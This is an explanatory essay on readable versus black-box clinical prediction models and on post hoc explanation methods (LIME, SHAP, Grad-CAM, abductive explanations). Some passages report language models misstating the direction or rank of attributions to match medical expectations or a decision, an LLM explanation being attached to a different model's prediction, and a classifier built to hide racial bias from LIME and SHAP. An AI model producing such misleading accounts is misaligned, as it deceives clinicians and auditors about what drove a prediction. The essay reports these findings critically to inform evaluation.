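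Older results supported her. On the pneumonia data in 2015, the additive model with pairs had a higher AUC (0.857) than random forests (0.846) or boosted trees (0.849). But black boxes for patient records have improved since then. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) surveys the most important new ones, foundation models for tables. The best known, TabPFN, is a neural network that its developers trained on millions of artificial tables. A hospital gives TabPFN a table of past patients with their outcomes, along with the new patient, and the network returns a prediction in one pass, without the usual step of fitting the model to the hospital's data. The latest version accepts up to a million past patients. This process produces no formula for that hospital's patients that anyone could print out and read.

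Several studies from 2026 compare TabPFN or boosted trees with logistic regression:

- Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, used eight datasets from one Chinese hospital.
- *Utilizing prior-data-fitted networks and in-context learning* predicts bleeding in the brain after doctors have reopened a blocked artery.
- *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson’s disease using TabPFN* uses a small group of patients and ten inputs.
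- *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) covers nine classification datasets, including one on kidney disease.

The table shows some of their AUCs, from the smallest gap to the largest.

| Data | Logistic regression | Black box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital, dataset 2 | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.001 |
| Bleeding in the brain, external patients | 0.949 | 0.955 | 0.006 |
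| Chinese hospital, dataset 5 | 0.887 | 0.901 | 0.014 |
| Chinese hospital, dataset 1 | 0.831 | 0.887 | 0.056 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.728 | 0.822 | 0.094 |
| Kidney disease | 0.688 | 0.818 | 0.130 |

Small gaps are common. On the other eight datasets in the last study, regression and TabPFN were within 0.02 of each other, and regression was slightly ahead on two. But the kidney gap is large, and it would be hard to call the trade-off a myth for a hospital with similar data. The Parkinson's gap is also large, though uncertain because the sample is small.

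The study of bleeding in the brain also compared TabPFN with three older clinical tools, whose AUCs were 0.66 to 0.763. A new logistic regression achieved nearly all of TabPFN's improvement over these tools, so comparing TabPFN with the older tools alone would exaggerate the benefit of using a black box.

A gap in AUC doesn't always change decisions. On dataset 1 from the Chinese hospital, TabPFN identified 88% of the patients with the outcome and regression identified 84%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Finding four more of every hundred such patients could well justify a black box if the condition is serious and treatable. On dataset 3, TabPFN had a clearly higher AUC than every other model, but at the thresholds that Wu and colleagues used, it identified only 7.7% of the patients with the outcome, against 6.5% for regression. Neither model would be much use for finding these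 patients unless the threshold were lowered.

*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) shows that hospitals may not need the newest black box, but it doesn't support Rudin's case for doing without one. TabPFN beat the best older method on only two of twelve tasks, and most differences were within 0.02. However, the best older method on all twelve tasks was a combination of many trees, never logistic regression or a single decision tree. Similarly, in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), boosted trees outperformed TabPFN's latest version on two intensive care datasets.

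Neither Wu and colleagues nor Shaktah and colleagues tested an explainable boosting machine. Logistic regression is the least flexible of the readable models, so these gaps may exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. Explainable boosting machines do not always match the accuracy of black boxes such as boosted trees, although *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the two as comparable. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) found that additive models still trailed boosted trees on a mixed set of datasets, usually by enough for a new method to improve on them. The new method closed about a third of the gap by letting an input have different curves under different conditions, for example one for smokers and another for non-smokers.

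Rudin is right that nobody should assume a trade-off between accuracy and readability, and on many patient records a readable model is almost as accurate as a black box. But calling the trade-off "largely a myth" goes too far in 2026, because on some records the black box is clearly better than the readable models people have tried. A hospital that sees a gap like the one in the kidney data should try an additive model with pairs before accepting a black box.

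### Doubts about simplicity

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) favours readable models in medicine but doubts that simple ones will be enough. He distinguishes strong interpretability, which uses a simple model such as a regression or a decision tree, from moderate interpretability, which combines a neural network with parts that people can read. Where a neural network performs extremely well, as on medical images, he thinks a regression or tree is unlikely to match it. He also points out that the case against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is empirical, so a new kind of model could overturn it. TabPFN has arguably done so for some patient records.

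Grote also questions how much people gain from being able to read a model. He cites research in which people struggled to notice errors even in quite simple models, because they had too much information to take in. Medical knowledge is incomplete, so a reader may see a relationship clearly and still not know whether it is real. For example, the age curve in the pneumonia model jumps at 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether doctors treated patients over 85 differently or the jump was an artefact.

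He still prefers readable models, mainly because he expects their performance to be more stable from one hospital to another. He cites evidence that the top results on medical imaging benchmarks partly reflect noise. This is a good reason to ignore small leads on these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that readable models hold up better at new hospitals. A regression can also fail at a new hospital, for instance if the laboratory measures something differently, although its readability gives people a better chance of finding out why.

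### Readable parts in image models

None of the models above works directly on pixels, so developers have tried to make part of a neural network readable, which is Grote's moderate form.

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network scores a fixed list of named findings in the image, and a simple model, often a regression, calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. For a pneumothorax, the findings might be a visible edge of the collapsed lung, an absence of lung markings beyond it, and a windpipe pushed to one side. A radiologist can correct these scores, which an ordinary classifier doesn't provide. If the network gives the first finding 0.9 but she can see that the "edge" is a fold of skin, she can change the score to 0 and let the model recalculate.

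Only the second step is readable. The path from the pixels to "visible edge" is as opaque as in any other network, and the score could depend partly on a ward label in the corner of the film. If the developers train both steps together to get the diagnosis right, the network can also learn to use small differences in the scores, such as 0.88 rather than 0.91, to encode information about something that isn't on the list. The regression would still use that information, but it would appear to be the effect of a listed finding. Forcing each finding to be a plain yes or no limits this leak but may make the diagnosis less accurate. The approach also requires experts to label the findings in the training images, and a useful sign that nobody thought to list can affect the diagnosis only through such a leak.

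Prototype networks classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples. During training, the network selects small regions of training images as typical examples, or prototypes, of each class. It then scores how closely regions of a new image resemble these prototypes and adds up the weighted scores to choose a class. Rudin's example is a bird classifier that matches the head, throat and feathers of a new bird to those of known sparrows. She emphasizes that the network uses these matches in its own calculation, so her objection to explanations that only imitate a black box doesn't apply. She also reports that the prototype networks built so far were about as accurate as the networks they were based on.

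Grote discusses a medical version, built by Alina Barnett and colleagues in 2021 to judge whether a breast lump on a mammogram is malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps on some of the training images, and the training penalised the network for using irrelevant parts of the picture. The network's AUC was about 0.84, against 0.91 for the radiologists. Grote notes that it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have done on the same task, so we don't know how much making the network readable reduced its performance, if at all.

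A prototype shows the radiologist which two regions the network matched, but not why they matched. Two lumps might both have jagged edges, or the two images might just have the same brightness or grain. The network calculates similarity from numbers in its hidden layers, and those numbers aren't labeled with the features they represent.

Grote therefore asks whether building such a component into the last layers of a network is any different from adding an explanation to a finished one. It is different at the last step, because the model recalculates the diagnosis if someone removes a prototype or changes the score for a finding, whereas erasing part of a heat map doesn't affect the diagnosis. Everything before that step poses the same problem as any black box and needs the same tests.

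## Explaining predictions from patient records after the fact

A black-box model of patient records has no formula to read, so hospital staff have to learn about it by changing a patient's record and running the model again. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for doing this systematically. Both give each input feature a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the prediction. They work on any model, including boosted trees and TabPFN.

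### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It imitates the black box with a small linear model that only has to be right for patients similar to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. To explain one patient's predicted risk, the program does the following:

1. It makes several thousand altered copies of her record, each with some of the values changed.
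2. It runs the black box on every copy and stores the predicted risks.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the real patient.
4. It picks a handful of inputs and fits a linear regression to the weighted copies, using only those inputs.

The coefficients of that regression are the explanation. Using 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop.

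*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) shows LIME's output for a 36-year-old woman whom a random forest classified as diabetic. The largest scores were 0.319 for glucose above 139 and 0.114 for body mass index above 36.38. The scores apply to ranges because the software had divided each measurement into bands. A doctor who saw only "body mass index: 0.114", without the band, could not tell that the woman's index of 36.4 was barely in the top band.

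LIME can also help developers find shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome. This problem would be hard to find from the predictions alone but easy to spot in an explanation that listed "patient ID" among the reasons.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied them to predictions and called the result SHAP. The players are the patient's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for that patient and its average prediction for a set of reference patients.

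The calculation starts from that average, as if nobody knew anything about her, and adds her inputs one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the prediction when it enters. That change can depend on which inputs are already there, so SHAP averages it over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the score for input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the others vary as they do among the reference patients.

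Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores, only SHAP combines three properties: the scores add up exactly to the prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. For a linear model with independent inputs, SHAP values equal the contributions a doctor can work out by hand from the coefficients.

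Calculating Shapley values exactly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Six inputs form 64 sets, but 30 form more than a billion, so most software estimates the values. One common method, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear regression to altered copies of the record, as LIME does, but chooses the weights so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, a random forest predicted that one patient's risk of heart disease was about 19 percentage points below the average. The type of chest pain lowered the prediction by 15 points, the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram raised it by 14, and the other inputs accounted for the rest of the difference.

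### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose a black-box model uses lactate and blood pressure to predict a patient's risk of death. For a reference patient with normal values, the predicted risk is 10%. High lactate alone raises it to 20%, low blood pressure alone raises it to 15%, and the two together raise it to 45%. We want to explain the prediction for a patient who has both.

Adding lactate first raises the risk from 10% to 20%, or 10 points. Adding it after blood pressure raises the risk from 15% to 45%, or 30 points, so its average contribution is 20 points. Blood pressure adds 5 points if it is added first and 25 if it is added second, for an average of 15. The two averages add up to 35 points, the full increase from 10% to 45%.

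A purely additive model, in which high lactate always adds 20 points and low blood pressure always adds 15, gives this patient the same risk and the same SHAP values.

| | Model with an interaction | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with normal values | 10% | 10% |
| Risk with high lactate alone | 20% | 30% |
| Risk with low blood pressure alone | 15% | 25% |
| Risk with both | 45% | 45% |
| SHAP value for lactate | 20 points | 20 points |
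| SHAP value for blood pressure | 15 points | 15 points |
| Risk after correcting lactate | 15% | 25% |

A doctor who sees "lactate: +20 points" might expect a normal lactate to bring the risk down to 25%. That is true of the additive model, but in the model with an interaction the risk falls to 15%. If her hospital escalates care when the risk is above 20%, the patient would qualify at 25% but not at 15%.

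Both SHAP values are calculated correctly. In the model with an interaction, 20 of the 45 points appear only when both problems are present. SHAP splits those 20 points equally, although correcting either problem would remove all of them. An attribution divides up the prediction the model made, so it doesn't show what the model would predict if an input changed. Finding that out requires changing the input and running the model again. Even then, the change in the prediction, like a regression coefficient, isn't the effect of a treatment.

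### Choices that change the answer

**Reference patients.** Suppose the hospital compares the same patient with people in intensive care who all have low blood pressure and normal lactate. The starting risk in the model with an interaction is now 15%. Her blood pressure gets no points because it matches theirs, and her lactate gets all 30. As in the MELD example, the points depend on the comparison group, so a display should name that group.

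The default comparison group is often the patients in the training data. In the heart disease example, their average predicted risk is about 53%, so a patient with a risk of about one in three counted as low-risk. Compared with a family doctor's patients, whose average risk is perhaps 5%, the same prediction would be alarming, and most of the points would have to be positive. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that the "average" patient in a dataset may not represent typical clinical cases.

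**Neighbourhood size.** LIME's user has to choose how quickly the weights shrink as the copies become less like the patient. With lactate and blood pressure each either normal or abnormal, the record has only four possible versions. If LIME weights all four equally in the model with an interaction, it gives lactate 20 points and blood pressure 15, the same as SHAP. If it gives almost no weight to the version least like her, in which both values are normal, the scores approach 30 and 25. Those are the reductions she would get from correcting lactate alone or blood pressure alone, which the doctor wanted to know. But they add up to 55 points, when her risk is only 35 points above the reference patient's.

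Unlike SHAP values, LIME comes with a measure of error that can reveal an interaction. With equal weights, its linear model misses each of the four risks by 5 points when there is an interaction and fits them perfectly when there is none. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black box is highly non-linear even for records close to the patient's. They suggest estimating the error and showing it to the user, and a hospital should insist on seeing it.

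**Correlated inputs.** Suppose a model uses creatinine and ignores urea, in patients whose urea always rises with creatinine. The average risk is 10%, and a patient with high values of both has a risk of 30%. One way to calculate v(S) is to fill in the unknown inputs from random reference patients, as if the inputs were independent. Creatinine then gets all 20 percentage points of the difference and urea gets none, but the program has to run the model on patients with high creatinine and normal urea, who don't exist in these data. The other way is to fill in only values that fit the known ones. High urea then implies high creatinine, so each gets 10 points, even though the model ignores urea.

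Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in a way that accounts for dependence between inputs, but their practical methods often assume independence. The independent version is better for checking what a model uses, since it can't credit an input that the formula ignores. The dependent version suits a reader who wants to know which facts in the record point towards high risk. Related inputs can also be scored as a group. A combined score for "kidney function" would be 20 points under either calculation. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes grouped attributions instead.

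Correlated inputs also make attributions change when developers retrain a model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied global rankings, which order inputs by the average size of their SHAP values over many patients. In 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed could reverse the order of some inputs. They also gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it always places one input above the other.

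Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the attributions, which cut reversals to below 1% and ranks interchangeable inputs as tied. But the average doesn't describe the single model a hospital has installed, in which creatinine may count for more than urea even if the average ranks them as tied. The average is therefore a good guide to what the data support but a poor explanation of why a particular alarm went off, unless the hospital bases its alarms on the average of the models' predictions.

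### Checking an attribution

The easiest way to check a LIME explanation is to run LIME again. It makes its altered copies at random, so a second run can produce different scores for the same patient and model. If the top inputs change places, either LIME used too few copies or the inputs' scores are too close for their order to matter. A stable result can still be wrong, because a flaw in the method will affect every run.

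Comparing explanation methods is a stronger check, and the methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, which are on different scales. They cared about whether the methods picked the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same signs.

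Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. For example, if one method's top three inputs are lactate, age and potassium, in that order, and another's are lactate, potassium and sodium, they share two of the three but only one in the same position. They compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on criminal justice records, credit records, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that used only seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement tended to be greater with more inputs and more complex models, so methods may disagree even more on hospital records with hundreds of columns.

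Some of this disagreement is harmless. Some methods measure how steeply the prediction changes at the patient's current values, and others measure how far the patient is from a reference. If risk levels off once lactate passes 8, a patient with a lactate of 10 has a slope of zero and a large SHAP value, and both are correct. In the study, methods of the same type often agreed closely and disagreed with the other type. But practitioners rarely resolved a disagreement by asking which question they needed answered. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

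*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a black-box model so that explanation methods agree about it. This would spare users the confusion of conflicting explanations, but agreement isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, since two methods can make the same mistake. Developers who do this still need to test the explanations against the model.

The most direct way to test a post hoc explanation is to delete the inputs it ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes the usual two-part procedure for text. The first part is to run the model on the highest-scoring words alone, which are sufficient evidence if the prediction stays the same. The second is to remove those words and run the model on the rest of the text. If the prediction still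 doesn't change, the explanation is incomplete.

Deleting a value from a patient's record means replacing it, usually with a typical one. The effect should be compared with that of replacing the same number of low-ranked inputs. Choosing the replacement raises the same difficulties as choosing reference patients. For example, a typical urea alongside a very high creatinine may be a combination absent from the model's training data.

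Passing this test is stronger evidence that SHAP ranks the features correctly than that its scores are accurate. In both lactate models, correcting lactate lowers the risk more than correcting blood pressure does, so SHAP ranks them correctly. But in the model with an interaction, SHAP gives lactate 20 points, while correcting it lowers the risk by 30.

Another version of the test retrains the model without the top inputs. This requires access to the training process, which the buyer of a commercial product rarely has. It also measures something slightly different, because a model retrained without creatinine can learn to use urea instead.

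All these checks depend on the developer being honest. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a classifier can discriminate by race while LIME and SHAP produce explanations that look innocuous. A hospital therefore has to check a vendor's model for bias by comparing its predictions and errors between groups of real patients, because the explanations can't rule bias out.

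### What an attribution can't predict

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem in the lactate example is general. Their result covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction. It is linear if, when inputs don't interact, each input's score depends only on its own part of the model.

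Suppose a user wants to know whether a small rise in one input would raise or lower a prediction, and has only the attribution to go on. She can adopt any rule she likes, such as "a positive score means that the risk rises with the input." The rule's sensitivity is the share of cases in which it detects a rise when there is one, and its specificity is the share in which it correctly reports no rise. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in the worst case over all the models she might be facing:

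sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1. So without further assumptions about the model, she can't be sure of doing better than a guess.

The proof works because SHAP depends on the model's output for the reference patients, who may be very unlike the patient whose prediction is being explained. For any behaviour near that patient and any SHAP score, there is a model that behaves that way near her and whose behaviour far from her produces exactly that score. Such a model can be piecewise linear with only a few pieces, which an ordinary neural network can represent.

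A patient with dangerously low potassium gets a positive score for it, but raising her potassium would lower her risk. In the additive pneumonia model, a 70-year-old gets a score near zero for age, even though a few more years would raise the predicted risk considerably. That increase is clear from the graph but not from the score alone.

A Shapley value near zero doesn't establish that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a trial's survival result, but Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that drew this conclusion about certain criteria.

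One reply is that the theorem concerns the worst case, and that post hoc methods may work better on models trained on real data. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite an experiment that gives this some support, in which post hoc explanations helped people predict a model's responses. The theorem also has exceptions, since all the usual methods recover a linear model correctly.

But Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked how well each method's explanations could be used to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple slopes did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably, and no method did much better than chance on images. None of the tabular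 datasets contained patient records, so the results may not carry over exactly, but they are still a strong reason not to use SHAP values to predict the effect of changing an input.

The remedy is to test the model directly by changing its inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues made 20 copies of each example, varied one input across them and ran the model on each copy to establish the right answers for their experiments. A hospital can quickly do the same with a patient's lactate and plot the results as a curve. Varying several inputs at once takes more runs. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a small change to the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, provided that the output can't change too abruptly.

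SHAP values can still point a developer to a suspicious input, which she can then test with queries like these.

### Explanations with a guarantee

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) argues that SHAP can fail even at ranking inputs. In one of its examples, relabeled here in medical terms, a model assigns every patient on dialysis a risk of 40%. For everyone else, the risk is 50% if potassium is high and 10% if it is normal. The four combinations of dialysis status and potassium level are equally common, so the average risk is 35%.

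For a dialysis patient with high potassium, dialysis alone sets the predicted risk at 40%, and her potassium makes no difference. If dialysis enters the calculation first, it raises the risk from 35% to 40%. If it enters after potassium, it lowers the risk from 45% to 40%. SHAP averages these two changes, so dialysis gets a score of zero, while the same method gives potassium +5 points. SHAP has therefore given all the credit to potassium, which had no effect on her prediction, and none to dialysis, which determined it. The deletion test would expose the error, because replacing her potassium value leaves the risk at 40%.

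An abductive explanation avoids this. It is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the model's output regardless of the other inputs, and from which nothing can be removed without losing the guarantee. For this patient, the only abductive explanation is "on dialysis". A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of inputs that could change the output if their values changed. For this patient, that is also dialysis.

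These explanations can distinguish between the two lactate models, which SHAP couldn't. Suppose an alarm sounds at a predicted risk of 20% or more. In the model with an interaction, high lactate alone triggers the alarm but low blood pressure alone doesn't, so correcting lactate would silence it. In the additive model, either problem alone triggers the alarm, so it would continue until both were corrected.

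In *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, Sonna and Grastien (2026) apply abductive explanations to medical diagnosis. They emphasise that every patient with the same values for the inputs listed in an explanation is certain to get the same decision. A doctor could use this to check a model against a clinical rule. If guidelines treat a combination of symptoms as sufficient for a diagnosis, it should also be sufficient for the model.

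The guarantee covers every possible combination of the other inputs, including ones that no living patient has, so an explanation may need to list many inputs to rule out absurd cases. Proving the guarantee for a large model can also take a lot of computation. When the output is a continuous risk, someone has to decide how large a change counts as a different output, and a tolerance of five points may give a different explanation from a tolerance of one. The list also doesn't show how much each input matters. Létoffé and colleagues are working on this with corrected SHAP scores, which keep the Shapley formula but replace the average prediction, v(S), with a quantity derived from the logical definition of an explanation.

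Abductive explanations seem the better choice for alarms and other yes-or-no outputs from models with a modest number of inputs, because a doctor can act on a guarantee without knowing how the program found it.

### Turning attributions into prose

Clinicians may find a list of scores hard to use. Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025), in *From Explainability to Action*, argue that a SHAP plot handed to a psychiatrist in a 15-minute consultation is just more data to interpret. They propose, but haven't tested, having a language model write a short summary from the scores, clinical guidelines and the patient's history.

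*NEURON* (2026) reports a test of a similar system. On criteria meant to reflect human judgement, the written explanations scored 0.81 overall, compared with 0.56 for the raw SHAP output. The gap was wider on helping readers make sense of the prediction (0.79 against 0.27). The inputs mentioned in the text accounted for 94% of the total SHAP attribution. These are good results for readability and coverage, but an explanation can mention the right input and still misstate the direction of its effect.

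*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026) compared SHAP scores with the accounts that several language models wrote from them, using non-medical data such as credit and student records. The models copied at least 90% of the input values correctly on every dataset, but they were less accurate about the direction of each input's effect and its rank. Mistral Large, for example, got the direction right 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset, and the rank 72% to 85% of the time.

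The errors had two main causes. Sometimes a language model described an input according to what it would usually mean, rather than its score. In the credit data, for example, a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour, despite its label, but the models tended to describe it as a risk. At other times, they described helpful inputs as harmful to match an unfavourable decision.

Explanations that follow medical expectations instead of the model's scores could be harmful. The pneumonia models rated asthma as protective, and researchers discovered the problem because that looked absurd. A language model asked to describe the same scores might well write that asthma had raised the patient's risk. That description would match medical knowledge but hide the clue that something was wrong with the prediction model.

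Software can catch many of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one component extracts the rank, sign and value that a text gives for each input and compares them with the SHAP table. Another turns any mismatches into instructions for the language model to revise its text. This check is simple, and every clinical product should include it. But it tests the text against the SHAP table, not against the black box. If SHAP has given dialysis a score of zero, a summary that passes the check will leave dialysis out. The check also doesn't cover claims that aren't in the table, such as a physiological reason why potassium matters or a prediction that the risk will fall if potassium comes down. The lactate example shows that a language model can't work out such a prediction from SHAP values.

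A written explanation may even describe a different model from the one that made the prediction. In the diabetes system that Mannocci and colleagues tested, a random forest makes the prediction, while a language model with access to medical references makes its own diagnosis from the patient's record and explains it. If the two diagnoses match, as they did 82% of the time, the system shows the doctor the random forest's prediction with the language model's explanation.

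For the 36-year-old woman, the conclusion in the displayed text was based on her glucose alone, while LIME also gave noticeable scores to her body mass index and age. The matching diagnoses offer limited reassurance, since the second most common outcome in the test was that both models gave the same wrong diagnosis. The system can also rewrite LIME's scores in plain language, and that version is at least based on evidence about the forest. A hospital considering any such product should ask which model the text describes and have the original scores displayed beside the text.

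## Explaining image classifiers after the fact

Nobody can interpret an X-ray classifier the way they would a regression, because the classifier's inputs are pixels, and the same pixel can show a rib in one patient and the heart in another.

The features the network builds from pixels are no easier to interpret. A convolutional network, the usual kind in the studies below, slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records how strongly each spot matches it in a grid of numbers called a feature map. Later layers apply more filters to the earlier feature maps, so they respond to larger and more complex patterns. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides what any filter should respond to, so the feature maps have no labels describing what they represent.

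DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, fitted a logistic regression to 1,024 features from a trained network. The result is a weighted sum, like the blood-test score, and a reader can look up each coefficient. But nobody can say what the individual features represent, so the regression is as much a black box as the network.

### Grad-CAM

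Most explanations of medical images are therefore post hoc, and Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most common methods. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, a paper on chest X-ray classifiers, puts its popularity down to being simple and practical. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method. It uses the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to complex patterns but still preserve their positions in the image. The software does the following:

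1. It runs the image through the network and stores the feature maps from that layer.
2. For a chosen diagnosis, it calculates a gradient at every position in every feature map. The gradient is how fast the diagnosis's score would rise if the number at that position rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients across each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results together and replaces any negative total with zero.
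5. It stretches the final grid over the image and colours it.

In symbols, with y as the diagnosis's score, Aₖ as feature map k and Z as the number of positions in a map:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Two 2×2 feature maps illustrate the arithmetic. Map A is [1, 0; 0, 2], with a semicolon separating the rows, and has a weight of 0.8. Map B is [0, 2; 0, 1] and has a weight of −0.5, so the pattern it responds to counts against the diagnosis.

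| Position | 0.8 × map A | −0.5 × map B | Total | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Top right | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The finished heat map is [0.8, 0; 0, 1.1]. It no longer shows the evidence against the diagnosis, so the top right corner, where that evidence was strongest, looks the same as the bottom left corner, where there was no evidence at all. If the diagnosis is pneumothorax and map B responds to normal lung markings, a radiologist would want to know that the network had detected them in the top right corner.

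Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because, in a photograph, they probably belong to other objects. Maps that kept them sometimes highlighted more than the target object. Dropping them makes sense for outlining a cat, but a diagnosis also depends on the evidence against it. The same paper offers a partial remedy by reversing the sign of the gradients and drawing a second map. In the example, the second map is [0, 1; 0, 0], which recovers the evidence against the diagnosis in the top right corner. The bottom right corner also contained 0.5 of evidence against the diagnosis, but neither map shows it because the 1.6 in favour outweighed it.

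A heat map also doesn't show what probability the network assigns to the diagnosis, because the software can draw one for any label. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The probabilities for the dog and the cat were practically zero, yet the maps for those labels still highlighted the right animals. The paper presents this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to tampering. It is also a warning for radiologists, since a neat patch of colour at the edge of the lung could appear even if the network had all but ruled out pneumothorax.

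### Randomising the network

A heat map that explains a network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ("saliency map" is another name for a heat map). In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map after each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. If the map for a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

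Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did plain gradients, which measure how the score responds to each pixel. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its crisp, detailed pictures hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. On a chest X-ray, outlines of the ribs and heart would therefore look convincing whatever the network had learned.

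Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. After several of the model's layers were randomised, people could still make out the bird in the method's map of a test photograph. But the signs were scrambled, so the map no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for the label and which against it. Someone comparing the two maps by eye could easily have missed this.

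*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the test, arguing that a fair comparison has to eliminate confounding factors. It describes custom tasks on which guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients in a modified version of the test. Failing the test is therefore a reason to distrust a method on a particular task, but it doesn't prove the method useless everywhere. Passing is even weaker evidence, because a map can change with the network's weights and still misrepresent what the network computed.

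### Tests on chest X-rays

Adebayo and colleagues used everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays, using one dataset for pneumothorax and another for pneumonia. They repeated the weight randomisation test and also tested whether a map covers the diseased area and whether it stays similar after the network is retrained.

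To judge location, Arun and colleagues scored how well each map matched outlines or boxes marking the disease, with 1 as a perfect score. For pneumothorax, the highest score was 0.224, from XRAI, a method that highlights whole regions. As a low benchmark, they averaged the outlines from the other images into a single shape and used it for every patient. This shape scored 0.142 without using the patient's X-ray, and Grad-CAM did not do significantly better. A network trained to outline pneumothoraces scored 0.404.

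The table shows the results for five of the methods. Where there are two answers, the first is for pneumothorax and the second for pneumonia.

| Method | Locates disease better than the fixed average shape | Changes when the weights are random | Stays similar after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No | Yes | No / Yes |
| XRAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | No | Yes | No / Yes |
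| Guided Grad-CAM | No | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | No | No | No |

XRAI was the best at locating disease, but its maps changed too little when the network's weights were random, so they depend too little on the network they are meant to explain. A buyer who chose a method by how often it highlighted the right place would still have picked XRAI.

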